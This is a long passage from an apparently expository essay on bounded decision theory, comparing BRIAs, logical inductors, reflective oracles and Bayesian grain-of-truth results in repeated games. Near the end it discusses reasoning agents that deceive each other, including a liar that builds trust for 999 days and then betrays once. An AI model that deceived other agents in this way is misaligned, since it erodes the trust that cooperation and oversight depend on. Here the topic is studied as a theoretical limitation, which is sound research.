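| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | R | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | R | 0.2 |
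| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | S | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | S | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | S | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | R | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.24 | S | 0.5 |

In the first round, the second hypothesis pays 0.9, gets back 0.2 and receives an allowance of 0.25, which leaves it with 0.55. After another loss, it can no longer outbid the first hypothesis, which pays 0.5 and gets 0.5 back whenever it wins. The second hypothesis slowly regains money from its allowance until it wins again in round 6, and then loses that money at once. Its next wins come in rounds 19, 62 and 205. Each wait is roughly three times as long as the one before, because the allowance shrinks. The second hypothesis never stops winning, but the share of rounds it wins goes to zero.

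The allowance must give every hypothesis an infinite amount in total, and the average amount handed out per round so far must go to zero. The second condition prevents overestimation. Money leaves the accounts only when winning bids exceed rewards, and no account with money in it can fall below zero, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. If accounts start at zero, the allowance given above totals about 12.3 after a thousand rounds, so the average overestimation is at most about 0.012. After a million rounds, the bound is about 0.00002.

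The first condition gives coverage. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, it must have less money than it promised, and so less than 1. Its total allowance grows without limit, so it can only have lost the money by winning auctions and failing to deliver what it promised, and those rounds serve as its tests.

In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld compares competition among accurate bidders to an ordinary competitive market. If one option pays 5 and another 10, and enough hypotheses can compute this, the winner will bid the full 10 and make no profit, because lower bids lose and a hypothesis that bids too high runs out of money.

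The auction adds very little computing time. If the hypotheses are all the programs that run in time proportional to some function g(t), the agent can run in time proportional to g(t)·q(t), where q can grow as slowly as we like. The agent only has to run the hypotheses that have received an allowance so far and find the highest bid. It doesn't need a slow search for prices like MarketMaker's. The host, Daniel Filan, recalled hearing that the logical induction algorithm takes doubly exponential time.

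The agent can't run within g(t), except in trivial cases where it nearly always has only one option or an estimate of 1. If it could, one of its own hypotheses could compute its choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. That hypothesis would outpromise the agent infinitely often, but the agent could never test it. Two BRIAs therefore can't each have hypotheses with enough time to run the other agent in full, just as two logical inductors can't each have traders that compute the other's prices.

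### Known, random and pseudorandom rewards

Suppose that in each round one option pays a fixed amount x<sub>t</sub>, and the other pays the 2<sup>t</sup>th binary digit of π. Computing that digit soon becomes impractical. The sensible policy is to choose the digit when x<sub>t</sub> is below 0.5 and x<sub>t</sub> when it is above. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a BRIA learns this policy if the digits are evenly distributed and the BRIA can't predict them better than chance.

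The proof uses two kinds of hypothesis. One recommends the fixed amount and promises exactly x<sub>t</sub>. The agent always receives that amount when it follows the recommendation, so its estimate must eventually be at least x<sub>t</sub>. The other kind recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half, say 0.49. Each test then adds 0.01 to the hypothesis's record on average, so the record rises without limit and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same holds for 0.499 and so on, so the estimate must rise to at least 0.5. The agent must therefore earn at least the larger of x<sub>t</sub> and 0.5 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by following the sensible policy in nearly every round.

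The paper proves more general versions of both steps. Suppose a fast program can compute L<sub>t</sub> and identify an option that gives a reward of at least L<sub>t</sub> whenever the agent takes it. Then, in the long run, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of L<sub>t</sub>. This protects the agent from schemes that extract money forever. In the problem with a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub>, the agent takes the certain 0.5 in nearly every round.

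In the version for random options, if the rewards for an option are independent draws with means that a fast program can compute, the agent will earn at least those means on average. Given a choice between a ticket with a 30% chance of paying 1 and a certain 0.25, it learns to earn at least 0.3 on average. The result also holds for pseudorandom rewards if no program as fast as the agent can pick out rounds whose average reward differs from the stated means. It covers physical coin tosses, unlike logical induction's theorem on frequencies, because a BRIA observes its rewards and doesn't need axioms to determine them.

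The theorem on guaranteed rewards implies that a BRIA also learns to turn down the extra gain in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees every choice. Like the inductors in the repeated games, it evaluates options evidentially. The guarantee doesn't extend to Garrabrant's version, where the predictor can't foresee exploration. There, following a hypothesis that recommends 10 and promises 107 would earn about 110 in each unforeseen test, so the agent would have to follow it. Changing the theory of choice doesn't solve this problem for an agent whose tests others can't predict.

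### The folk theorem

In a game, each BRIA's options are its possible moves, and its reward is its payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues' folk theorem covers two-player games with finitely many moves and payoffs between 0 and 1. It uses each player's maximin payoff, the most the player can guarantee with a fixed move, whatever the opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 0.2, the payoff when both players defect.

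By the theorem, if a joint distribution **c** over the two players' moves gives each player strictly more than its maximin payoff, then for any set of hypotheses each player may have, there are BRIAs covering those hypotheses whose long-run frequencies of play converge to a distribution arbitrarily close to **c**. Conversely, if both players' hypotheses include at least the simplest ones, which run in constant time, then any two BRIAs earn at least their maximin payoffs on average in the limit.

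The theorem allows very different outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Long-run play | A's average | B's average | Does the theorem allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes |
| They take turns defecting alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| A defects alone in 60% of rounds, both cooperate in the rest | 0.84 | 0.24 | yes |
| Both defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in 1% | 0.204 | 0.204 | yes |
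| A always defects, B always cooperates | 1 | 0 | no, because B gets less than 0.2 |

The existence part doesn't cover constant mutual defection, because that gives each player exactly 0.2, but it does cover patterns arbitrarily close to that. In the repeated-game argument for logical inductors, play approached correlated equilibria. Mutual cooperation isn't a correlated equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting while the other's move stayed the same.

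A myopic agent can go on cooperating even when some hypothesis promises 1 for defecting, because the proof is constructed so that this hypothesis fails its tests. Suppose that both agents always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 98% of rounds. In the remaining 2%, one player tests hypotheses while the other defects, which is the worst move for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then earns 0.2 in each test, so its record falls by 0.8 every time. The agents earn about 0.595 on average, which is more than they estimated, so they don't overestimate and both requirements hold.

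The players must choose the test rounds at random, independently of the hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could promise 1 only in the rounds when the opponent was going to cooperate, and no test would count against it.

BRIAs cooperate because, in the rounds when they tested defection, the other player defected too. In the classical folk theorems for repeated games, players instead cooperate because they fear losing future rewards, which BRIAs don't consider. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast BRIAs with fictitious play and regret learning, both of which end in mutual defection.

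The theorem doesn't determine which outcome two BRIAs will reach, because the two requirements don't fix the agents' estimates, the timing of the tests or what the opponent does during them. The proof sets all of these to produce the desired outcome, and even has the two players randomise jointly. It therefore shows that cooperating BRIAs exist, but not that two agents built separately from auctions would come to cooperate. If each agent's tests of defection usually happened while the other was cooperating, each would earn 1 in those tests and learn to defect.

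In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld is fairly optimistic about games with one clearly good equilibrium, since players could presumably agree on it by talking. He worries more about asymmetric games with many equilibria, where each player prefers a different one.

The minimum payoff that the theorem guarantees can also be very low. In matching pennies, any fixed move can lose every time, so the maximin payoff is 0, and the theorem allows one player to win 99% of the rounds. The result on random rewards implies that a player could raise its guaranteed payoff to 0.5 if "flip a private coin" were one of its options. The paper's conclusion says that the theory justifies Nash equilibrium play, but the folk theorem permits far more than that. The conclusion also leaves open whether the frequencies of play converge to Nash or correlated equilibria.

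### Why not minimise regret?

Regret matching is much simpler and still gives players a guarantee, so a new theory of choice needs a reason to depart from it. Oesterheld objects to using regret in environments that predict the agent. Regret compares the agent's reward with what another option would have yielded in the same round, ignoring that the options' contents can depend on how the agent chooses.

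Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which this comparison recommends the worse policy. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option a<sub>1</sub>. The options pay

a<sub>1</sub>: 1/4 + p/2
a<sub>2</sub>: 1/4 + p/2 + p/4.

An agent that always takes a<sub>1</sub> has p = 1 and gets 0.75. Its regret is 0.25, because a<sub>2</sub> contained 1. An agent that always takes a<sub>2</sub> has p = 0 and gets 0.25, but it has no regret, because a<sub>1</sub> also contained 0.25. An agent that minimises regret therefore gets a third of the available reward.

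Many decision theorists wouldn't count this as an objection, because they think a rational agent should take a<sub>2</sub>, which always contains at least as much as a<sub>1</sub> by the time the agent chooses. Regret minimisers also need random numbers that the environment can't predict. The paper accepts that artificial agents can nearly always get them, but argues that a theory of rationality shouldn't depend on having them. This point has little practical importance for two bidding programs that can each draw private random numbers. The case for BRIAs is stronger when other agents respond to a program's whole policy, for example because they can read its code.

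### Testing a belief and testing a choice

A logical inductor can test a new trader with little risk, because a trader with a tiny budget barely moves the prices but grows rich if it is right. An agent can't test a choice in small amounts like this. Oesterheld said on AXRP that he can ignore someone's predictions and still track whether they come true, but if he ignores advice to exercise more, he'll never learn whether the advice was good.

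A BRIA therefore has to keep following hypotheses that have done badly, in case the bad results were due to chance. If one of them recommends something disastrous, the agent will do it repeatedly, though less and less often. The guarantees concern average rewards, so a single catastrophe doesn't violate them.

For the same reason, a BRIA would make a poor substitute for a logical inductor. Suppose it had to name a fair price each day for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. It would eventually name 50 cents on nearly every day, but it would also name every other price infinitely often, because some hypothesis recommends each one. A logical inductor's price for a sentence converges. BRIA theory also doesn't require the agent's estimates to be consistent with one another as probabilities, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could require this.

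Hypotheses can specialise, as traders can in logical induction. They do this by promising 0 on all problems except the rare ones they handle well. Both theories' guarantees hold only in the limit. How quickly a BRIA learns depends on when the right hypothesis starts to receive money and on how many rounds the agent uses to test useless ones. A larger allowance brings in good hypotheses sooner but wastes more rounds on bad ones.

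BRIAs are also myopic. A BRIA takes a blue box that gives a high reward now even if taking it lowers the rewards for the next thousand rounds. An agent that negotiates with the same partners for years would need a theory that accounts for effects on later rewards.

Garrabrant's second obstacle also appears to remain. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent a bit that a powerful predictor doesn't know. The agent gets the number it takes, 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, it also gets 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. Taking 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1 would average (5 + 110)/2 = 57.5. But once the agent sees a 0, taking 5 only lowers its payoff by 5, so an agent that uses a logical inductor takes 10 every time and averages 10. The problem resembles bluffing in poker, where a player does better overall by sometimes playing a weak hand as if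 it were strong.

The auction seems to fail here too. Whenever the bit is 0, a hypothesis that recommends 10 and promises 10 keeps its promise exactly. A hypothesis that recommends 5 has to bid more than 10 to win, and then loses more than 5. It could recover that loss only by winning with low bids when the bit is 1, but other hypotheses would outbid it.

Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors combined with randomisation could be used to build BRIAs, which would connect the two theories. They also ask whether their theory could help build better real-world systems. In a later interview, AXRP's *49* (2026), Oesterheld discusses program equilibrium, in which programs can cooperate because they can read each other's source code.

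## Do reflective oracles handle mutual prediction better?

Two logical inductors of equal power can't simulate each other, and neither can two BRIAs, so each has to learn about the other without computing what it will do. In another line of research, all the agents share a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. With it, agents can form consistent predictions of each other, but no program can compute the oracle's answers.

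### The grain-of-truth problem

This research starts from a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 about Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game. Each player has a prior over its opponents' strategies, updates it after every round, and plays a best response to its current beliefs. The players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than ε by deviating, if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth.

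Even a small grain of truth is enough. Suppose B always plays heads and A gives this strategy a prior probability of 1/1,000. Then A's prior probability of an unbroken run of heads is at least 1/1,000, however long the run. That probability is the product of the probabilities A gives heads each day, so A can give heads a probability of one half or less on at most nine days. Ten such days would bring the product down to 1/1,024 or lower.

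The hard part is finding a set of strategies that includes the players' own best responses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy either cooperates forever or cooperates until a fixed day and defects from then on. If the opponent defects first, the strategy responds by defecting forever. With the earlier payoffs, suppose A is sure that B will first defect on day 10. Defecting on day 9 earns A 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 over the two days, while waiting until day 10 earns 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A's best response is to cooperate for eight days and then defect, which is also a strategy in the set. Two Bayesian players with priors over this set end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some day on.

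Adding one more strategy breaks this. Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first day and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose A is nearly sure that B plays tit-for-tat, and A values each day's payoff half as much as the previous day's. Always cooperating and always defecting are each worth 1.2 to A. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, is worth 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.33. This strategy isn't in the set, so a player who expects only strategies from the set would have no grain of truth about A.

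### Why the computable strategies are not enough

One candidate is the set of all computable strategies, meaning those a program can carry out. Suppose a program P forecasts an opponent's moves and gives positive prior probability to every strategy in this set. The opponent could then be a program that runs P each day and plays whichever of heads or tails P gives the lower probability, choosing heads in a tie. This strategy is computable, so P should learn to predict it. But P never gives the opponent's actual move a probability above one half. Therefore no program can forecast moves this way while giving positive prior probability to every computable strategy.

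A Bayesian player with a prior over all computable strategies has beliefs that no program can compute, and its best responses are generally not computable either. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call this a fundamental flaw in Solomonoff induction and in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that plans with it. Both assume that the world contains no equally powerful system. An ordinary oracle doesn't help. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same gap between a predictor and its hypotheses reappears for every oracle that gives fixed answers.

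*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing best responses one at a time doesn't help either. If agent 2 adds agent 1's strategy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and so does its best response. Agent 1 then has to add that new response to its hypotheses, which changes its own strategy. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to beliefs over that set.

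John Nachbar proved in 1997 that for games such as matching pennies, no set of strategies can satisfy four reasonable conditions together. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state them roughly as follows:

- Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
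- For every randomising strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one whose move the randomising strategy always makes with at least some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Matching pennies shows the conflict. Suppose A's strategy is in the set, and D is a deterministic strategy whose move A makes at least 10% of the time. The set also contains the strategy that beats D every round. If B plays that strategy, A could win nearly every round once it has learned to predict B. But A still makes D's move, which loses to B, at least 10% of the time, so A's strategy isn't close to a best response.

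### How a reflective oracle answers

A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may flip coins and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle is reflective if its answers follow these rules:

```
M outputs 1 with probability above p:    answer yes
M outputs 1 with probability below p:    answer no
M outputs 1 with probability exactly p:  answer yes or no, at random with any odds
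```

The last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would be wrong too. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle may randomise when the probability is exactly one half.

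Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle can satisfy these rules for all programs at once.

In matching pennies, let p be the probability that A plays heads and q the probability that B does. A wins if the coins match, so heads wins with probability q and tails with probability 1 − q. A writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

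(payoff from heads − payoff from tails + 1)/2 = (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q,

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. It plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. B wants the coins to differ, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. Each player asks one question and then moves, so neither simulates the other without end.

Only one pair of probabilities fits these rules. Suppose the oracle's answers led A to play heads 60% of the time. B's program would then output 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle would always answer no and B would always play tails. That would make q equal to 0, so A would always play tails too, which contradicts the 60% assumption. The same reasoning rules out every value of p except one half, and the oracle can randomise for A only if q is also one half. Both players therefore randomise evenly, as in the Nash equilibrium.

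Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that the probabilities with which such players move form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the players' questions. Each equilibrium also has a reflective oracle that produces it, so the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach. In Chicken, A goes straight and B swerves with one oracle, they do the reverse with another, and each goes straight 10% of the time with a third.

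A reflective oracle's answers can also come from Nash equilibria. For a finite set of n questions about programs that consult the oracle only about each other, at most k times each, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2k + 1) players whose equilibria supply the answers. Ten questions with at most three consultations each give a game with 70 players. Ten players represent the questions, 30 copy them so that the game can represent several independent calls to the oracle, and 30 keep the copies accurate.

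### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues use the oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their set of strategies contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, so it includes every computable strategy.

Some programs never produce a move, and no program can list exactly those that always do. The oracle solves this problem by dividing the missing probability between the moves. If a program plays heads with probability 0.3, plays tails with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns heads a fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Every program then counts as a strategy, so a list of all programs is also a list of all strategies in the set.

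A program with the oracle can therefore mix the forecasts of all these strategies, whereas no ordinary program can mix the forecasts of all computable strategies. To find a best response, it estimates the value of each move and queries the oracle about which move has the higher value. If two moves have equal value, the oracle may randomise between them, and either is optimal. The players' beliefs and best responses are in the set, so Bayesian players with priors over the whole set have a grain of truth about each other.

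The set avoids Nachbar's result by violating his condition on randomising strategies. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, on day t, queries the oracle about what the tth program on the list would do, and does the opposite. If that program is deterministic, the strategy gives its move zero probability that day. Every deterministic program is on the list, so none can be paired with this strategy as the condition requires.

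In 2001, Foster and Young proved another impossibility result for games whose payoffs include a tiny random amount. Two moves then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players in matching pennies don't randomise. Either they fail to predict each other, or one misses a chance to exploit the other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. Their solution depends on exact ties between moves, which the oracle can create by influencing the players' beliefs through the probability it fills in for programs that never finish.

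Leike and colleagues also show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when they have. The program takes the first k questions on a list and tries answers that are multiples of 2<sup>−k</sup>. It runs the programs that the questions are about for k steps and checks that the answers are consistent with the results. It then extends the answers to more questions, and backtracks if no extension is consistent. It revises each answer only finitely many times.

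A reflective oracle can't tell which programs halt. It may give the same answer for a program that never halts as for one that does, so its answers carry less information than a halting oracle's.

### Known games

More than twenty years passed between Kalai and Lehrer's theorem and the first rich set of strategies with a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that paper neither stated nor proved a fully correct solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem for known repeated games, and they supply one. In their version, each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's moves, but doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs or assume those players are rational. It starts with a prior that covers every strategy in the set, treats the other players' strategies as independent, and plays a best response.

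If all players do this, then for every ε there is a time after which they play almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, players who give almost no weight to future rounds eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, so it never needs to randomise. The oracle supplies the randomness when heads and tails have equal value.

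Agents here learn to play a Nash equilibrium rather than being assumed to play one. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian to start with equilibrium play. If an opponent in rock, paper, scissors has usually chosen rock, a Bayesian would choose paper instead of randomising evenly. This advantage disappears only if the opponent learns too.

### Unknown games

Bayesian players can fail if they don't know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies. Suppose A is almost certain that it will never get anything again if it departs from the cycle heads, heads, tails, and B believes the same about departing from constant heads. A then wins two thirds of the rounds and B wins one third, and neither departs because each expects to do worse if it does.

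B could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, and A could win every round by always playing heads. Neither tries its winning strategy, so neither discovers its mistake. Both players have a grain of truth, but their beliefs about untried moves stay wrong, as in the five-and-ten problem.

The remedy is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing under uncertainty. The player draws a hypothesis at random, with each hypothesis weighted by the probability the player currently gives it. The player acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then draws again. If B gives a 1% probability to hypotheses on which departing from constant heads is harmless and profitable, it acts on one of them in about 1% of its draws. When nothing terrible happens, B's beliefs shift toward those hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attributes the method's success to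 this randomness, which produces enough exploration to learn every environment in the class.

Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling to extend the result from repeated games to any computable game, even a single endless one that never repeats a situation. The players need not know the game, or even that other players exist. For every ε, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The strategies are limit-computable if the players share a limit-computable oracle.

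This guarantee compares a player only with the best it could do from its current position, so a player whose exploration has led to a permanent loss can still satisfy it. It also doesn't require players to learn how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes. If A never defects, for example, it may never find out whether B would have retaliated.

All these theorems require the players to use the same oracle. In Chicken, one reflective oracle makes A go straight and B swerve, and another does the opposite. If each player consulted the oracle that favoured it, both would go straight and crash. Sharing an oracle therefore solves part of the coordination problem before the game begins. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this critical assumption is hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

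### Agents that predict their own moves

The players in these theorems treat their own moves as separate from the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict both their own next actions and observations.

An agent's own move can then be evidence about someone else's. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks that the other player will make the same move as it does with probability s, whichever move that is. The expected payoffs are

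cooperate: 0.6s
defect: 0.2s + (1 − s) = 1 − 0.8s.

Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two identical copies have s equal to 1, so they cooperate and get 0.6 each. Fallenstein and colleagues' players would defect, because they compare the results of their possible moves while holding the other player's behaviour fixed.

The paper argues that agents should expect such similarities. Its prior favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the similar agents can share much of the same program. Similarities can also arise when several AI systems share a base model, or when separate agents find the same solution to a problem.

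The ordinary Nash equilibrium does not account for these connections, so the paper defines two other kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its moves relate to everyone else's. In an embedded equilibrium, each strategy is a best response given the agents' actual similarities. Agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, and to embedded equilibria under further conditions.

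The argument that logical inductors reach correlated equilibria relies on the assumption that a player can't infer anything about the others' moves from its own. An embedded equilibrium doesn't need this assumption, so it can cover identical copies. But even after agents converge to a *subjective* equilibrium, an agent could be wrong about what would happen if it made a different move, because its choice only has to be best according to its own beliefs.

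The paper introduces the reflective universal inductor to supply the grain of truth. This is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. It is an alternative to a reflective oracle, and the paper proves that such a predictor exists. It predicts actions and observations instead of pricing sentences, so it isn't a logical inductor despite the similar name. It covers all computable universes, so it can't itself be computable, by the argument about program P.

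Wyeth and colleagues reach a related result with reflective oracles. They study Self-AIXI, an agent proposed in 2023 that predicts its future actions instead of planning them, and picks the move with the best consequences given those predictions. The earlier work assumed that the agent's own strategy was among its hypotheses about itself. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that satisfies this assumption.

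### Learning part of a pattern

An agent often understands only part of another agent's behaviour. For example, agent B might send an arbitrary bit on each odd day and repeat it on the following even day. A predictor should learn this repetition even if the odd-day bits are unpredictable.

The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail at this. Kusum cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who constructed a sequence of this kind by using the predictor's forecasts to choose the odd bits. On infinitely many even days, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability that stays well below 1. They also showed that a normalised version of the predictor, whose probabilities add to 1, does learn fixed rules like this one. They left open whether it learns rules that specify only probabilities.

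Kusum shows that a Solomonoff predictor with a reflective oracle learns both kinds of rule. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule whenever it applies and otherwise copies the predictor's forecasts. A program with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the predictor's mixture already includes this hypothesis. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor has no such hypothesis because the programs in its mixture cannot compute its forecasts.

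The hypothesis and the predictor agree on odd days, so their forecasts can differ only on even days. If the hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, including fixed overheads, the predictor gives it a weight of at least 2<sup>−100</sup>. The product of the probabilities the predictor assigns to the correct even bits then never falls below 2<sup>−100</sup>, so the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times.

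A rule may also give only a range, such as "after A cooperates, B cooperates with probability at least 0.8". The predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1 if B really behaves this way. Kusum bounds the expected number of forecasts that fall outside the range by more than ε at

(description length in bits × ln 2) / (2ε²).

With 100 bits and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3,466 forecasts. The logical induction theorems give no comparable figure for how long an inductor takes to learn a rule about another agent. But the bound applies to a predictor that nobody can run, and the fixed overheads depend on how one encodes programs.

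The predictor is also calibrated on *every* sequence of bits, whatever the source. Suppose it keeps forecasting a 60% chance of heads when heads comes up 70% of the time. A rival hypothesis could forecast 72% instead. The ratio of the rival's probability for the observed sequence to the predictor's would then grow by about 2% a day on average, and would eventually exceed any limit. But the weight the predictor gives the rival limits this ratio, so the predictor can't keep making the error forever. The rival is analogous to a trader who buys when the price is too low.

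Kusum compares this with the calibration theorems for logical inductors. In general, an inductor's average error is guaranteed only to keep returning to zero. The average error of Kusum's predictor converges to zero because the predictor receives each bit before forecasting the next. Kusum's tests are narrower in one respect, because they select days only by the current forecast, while tests of a logical inductor can also use the date and past prices.

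This feedback makes a large difference in predicting B, the agent that switched sides in ever longer blocks. The rule "B repeats yesterday's move" is correct except on the first day of a block, when B's side is unpredictable. Kusum's theorem allows a rule to make no prediction on those days, so the predictor becomes almost certain of B's move on all the others. A logical inductor, whose traders don't see B's moves, keeps its price near one half throughout.

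### Do logical inductors have a computable grain of truth?

The approaches make different trade-offs.

| Approach | Computable? | What it assumes about other agents | What it proves about play | What it offers on unproven mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inductors | Yes, but far too slow to run | For games, that a player's own move is no evidence about the others' | An incomplete argument for correlated equilibria | Probabilities for every sentence before a proof arrives |
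| Players with a shared oracle, in Wyeth and colleagues | Only in the limit | They use the same oracle | Near-Nash play in known repeated games; near-best responses in unknown games with Thompson sampling | Answers to whatever a halting program could settle, without reasoning |
| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | No | They are part of a universe that the agent considers possible | Approximate subjective embedded equilibria | Predicts actions and observations, not sentences |
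| Kusum's predictor | Only in the limit | Nothing for calibration; a computable rule for partial patterns | Nothing, because it only predicts | Predicts observed bits, not sentences |

A reflective oracle removes most of the logical uncertainty that logical induction was designed to handle. Suppose a program computes the 87,653rd digit of π and outputs 1 if it is a 7. An agent can ask the oracle whether the program outputs 1 and immediately get the correct answer. The oracle can do this for any question that a halting program could settle, however long the program would take. The agents are therefore close to the omniscient players of classical game theory. The oracle lets them be consistent with each other, but it doesn't model reasoning with too little time.

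Logical inductors do model mutual prediction, but they don't have a grain of truth about each other in Kalai and Lehrer's sense. Inductor A's prices converge to the truth about any opponent that runs in polynomial time, but none of A's traders has time to run an inductor as powerful as A. The argument about program P shows that this problem has no general fix, because every computable forecaster has some computable opponent that it never learns to predict.

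Like Kusum's hypotheses, an inductor's traders can use the forecaster's own output, so each needs to know about only one kind of mistake. Logical induction allows this by showing traders the prices and requiring their trades to vary continuously with those prices. A reflective oracle allows it by randomising in borderline cases. But an inductor shows its traders only its own prices, while a shared oracle gives every agent access to all the others' forecasts.

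For agents of equal power, logical induction offers a weaker substitute for a grain of truth. Its guarantees limit A's average error about B, but A may never predict B's individual moves. The guarantees for BRIAs also hold without a grain of truth, but they permit many outcomes that aren't equilibria.

A computable version of the shared oracle would need a forecast that all the agents can see. Kakade and Foster's public forecast is an example, and it leads players to mixtures of Nash equilibria without using anything uncomputable. But someone has to compute the forecast, and all the players have to respond to it. Agents with separate inductors meet neither condition, so they would first need a way to share their beliefs.

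## Can bounded agents reach common knowledge, trust and cooperation?

Agents with separate inductors could share their beliefs by sending messages, but the 2016 theory does not include messages. Suppose inductor A asks inductor B for its price for a sentence φ, and B answers 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues do not define a step in which A takes in this answer. They also give no condition under which B would answer honestly, no rule for how far A should move its own price, and no number for what A and B believe as a group.

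Critch and Krueger (2020) present logical inductors as a model of a bounded reasoner in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They find it unclear what rules the beliefs of several reasoners should obey, especially when the reasoners compete and so have a motive to deceive each other. If one reasoner deceives another, the fault may lie with the deceived reasoner for failing to protect itself, with the deceiver for breaking a basic principle of communication, or with both. The properties Critch and Krueger list for inductors include well-calibrated predictions about other inductors, but none concerns deception. The calibration claim is somewhat too strong, since in general the theory guarantees only that the average error keeps returning to zero.

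They also note that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner can work out and gives no estimate of how much computation a task needs. Both gaps matter for trust because if B replies that it doesn't know whether φ is true, A can't rule out that B has already computed the answer.

### Lies and track records

A could receive B's messages through its deductive process, as long as the process records only that B made a claim. If it recorded the claim itself as true and B had lied, A's axioms would become inconsistent, and the theorems about A assume consistent axioms.

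The existing theorems cover some liars. Suppose B is a bookmaker with far more computing time than A. Each day B computes a remote digit of π and offers A a ticket on a wrong value. Let s<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the value that B names on day n is right", with B's source code written out. Every s<sub>n</sub> is disprovable, so by provability induction A's price for s<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches 0 as n grows. A therefore learns to refuse the tickets, although it can't check any of the digits in time.

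A liar who waits is harder to guard against. Suppose B tells the truth for 999 days, earning A a dollar each day, and lies on the thousandth, when A has $5,000 at stake. A loses $4,001 overall, even though its average error is tiny. If such days recurred forever and a fast program could identify them, A would eventually learn to distrust B on those days. But the guarantees don't rule out a single betrayal. The self-trust theorem doesn't help either, because it relates prices within one market.

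### Why common knowledge implies omniscience

Game theorists usually describe what a group believes in terms of common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates its effect with a puzzle in which three of the guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each guest can see every face but their own, so everyone already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy guests have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first two rings, but all three messy guests wipe their faces at the third.

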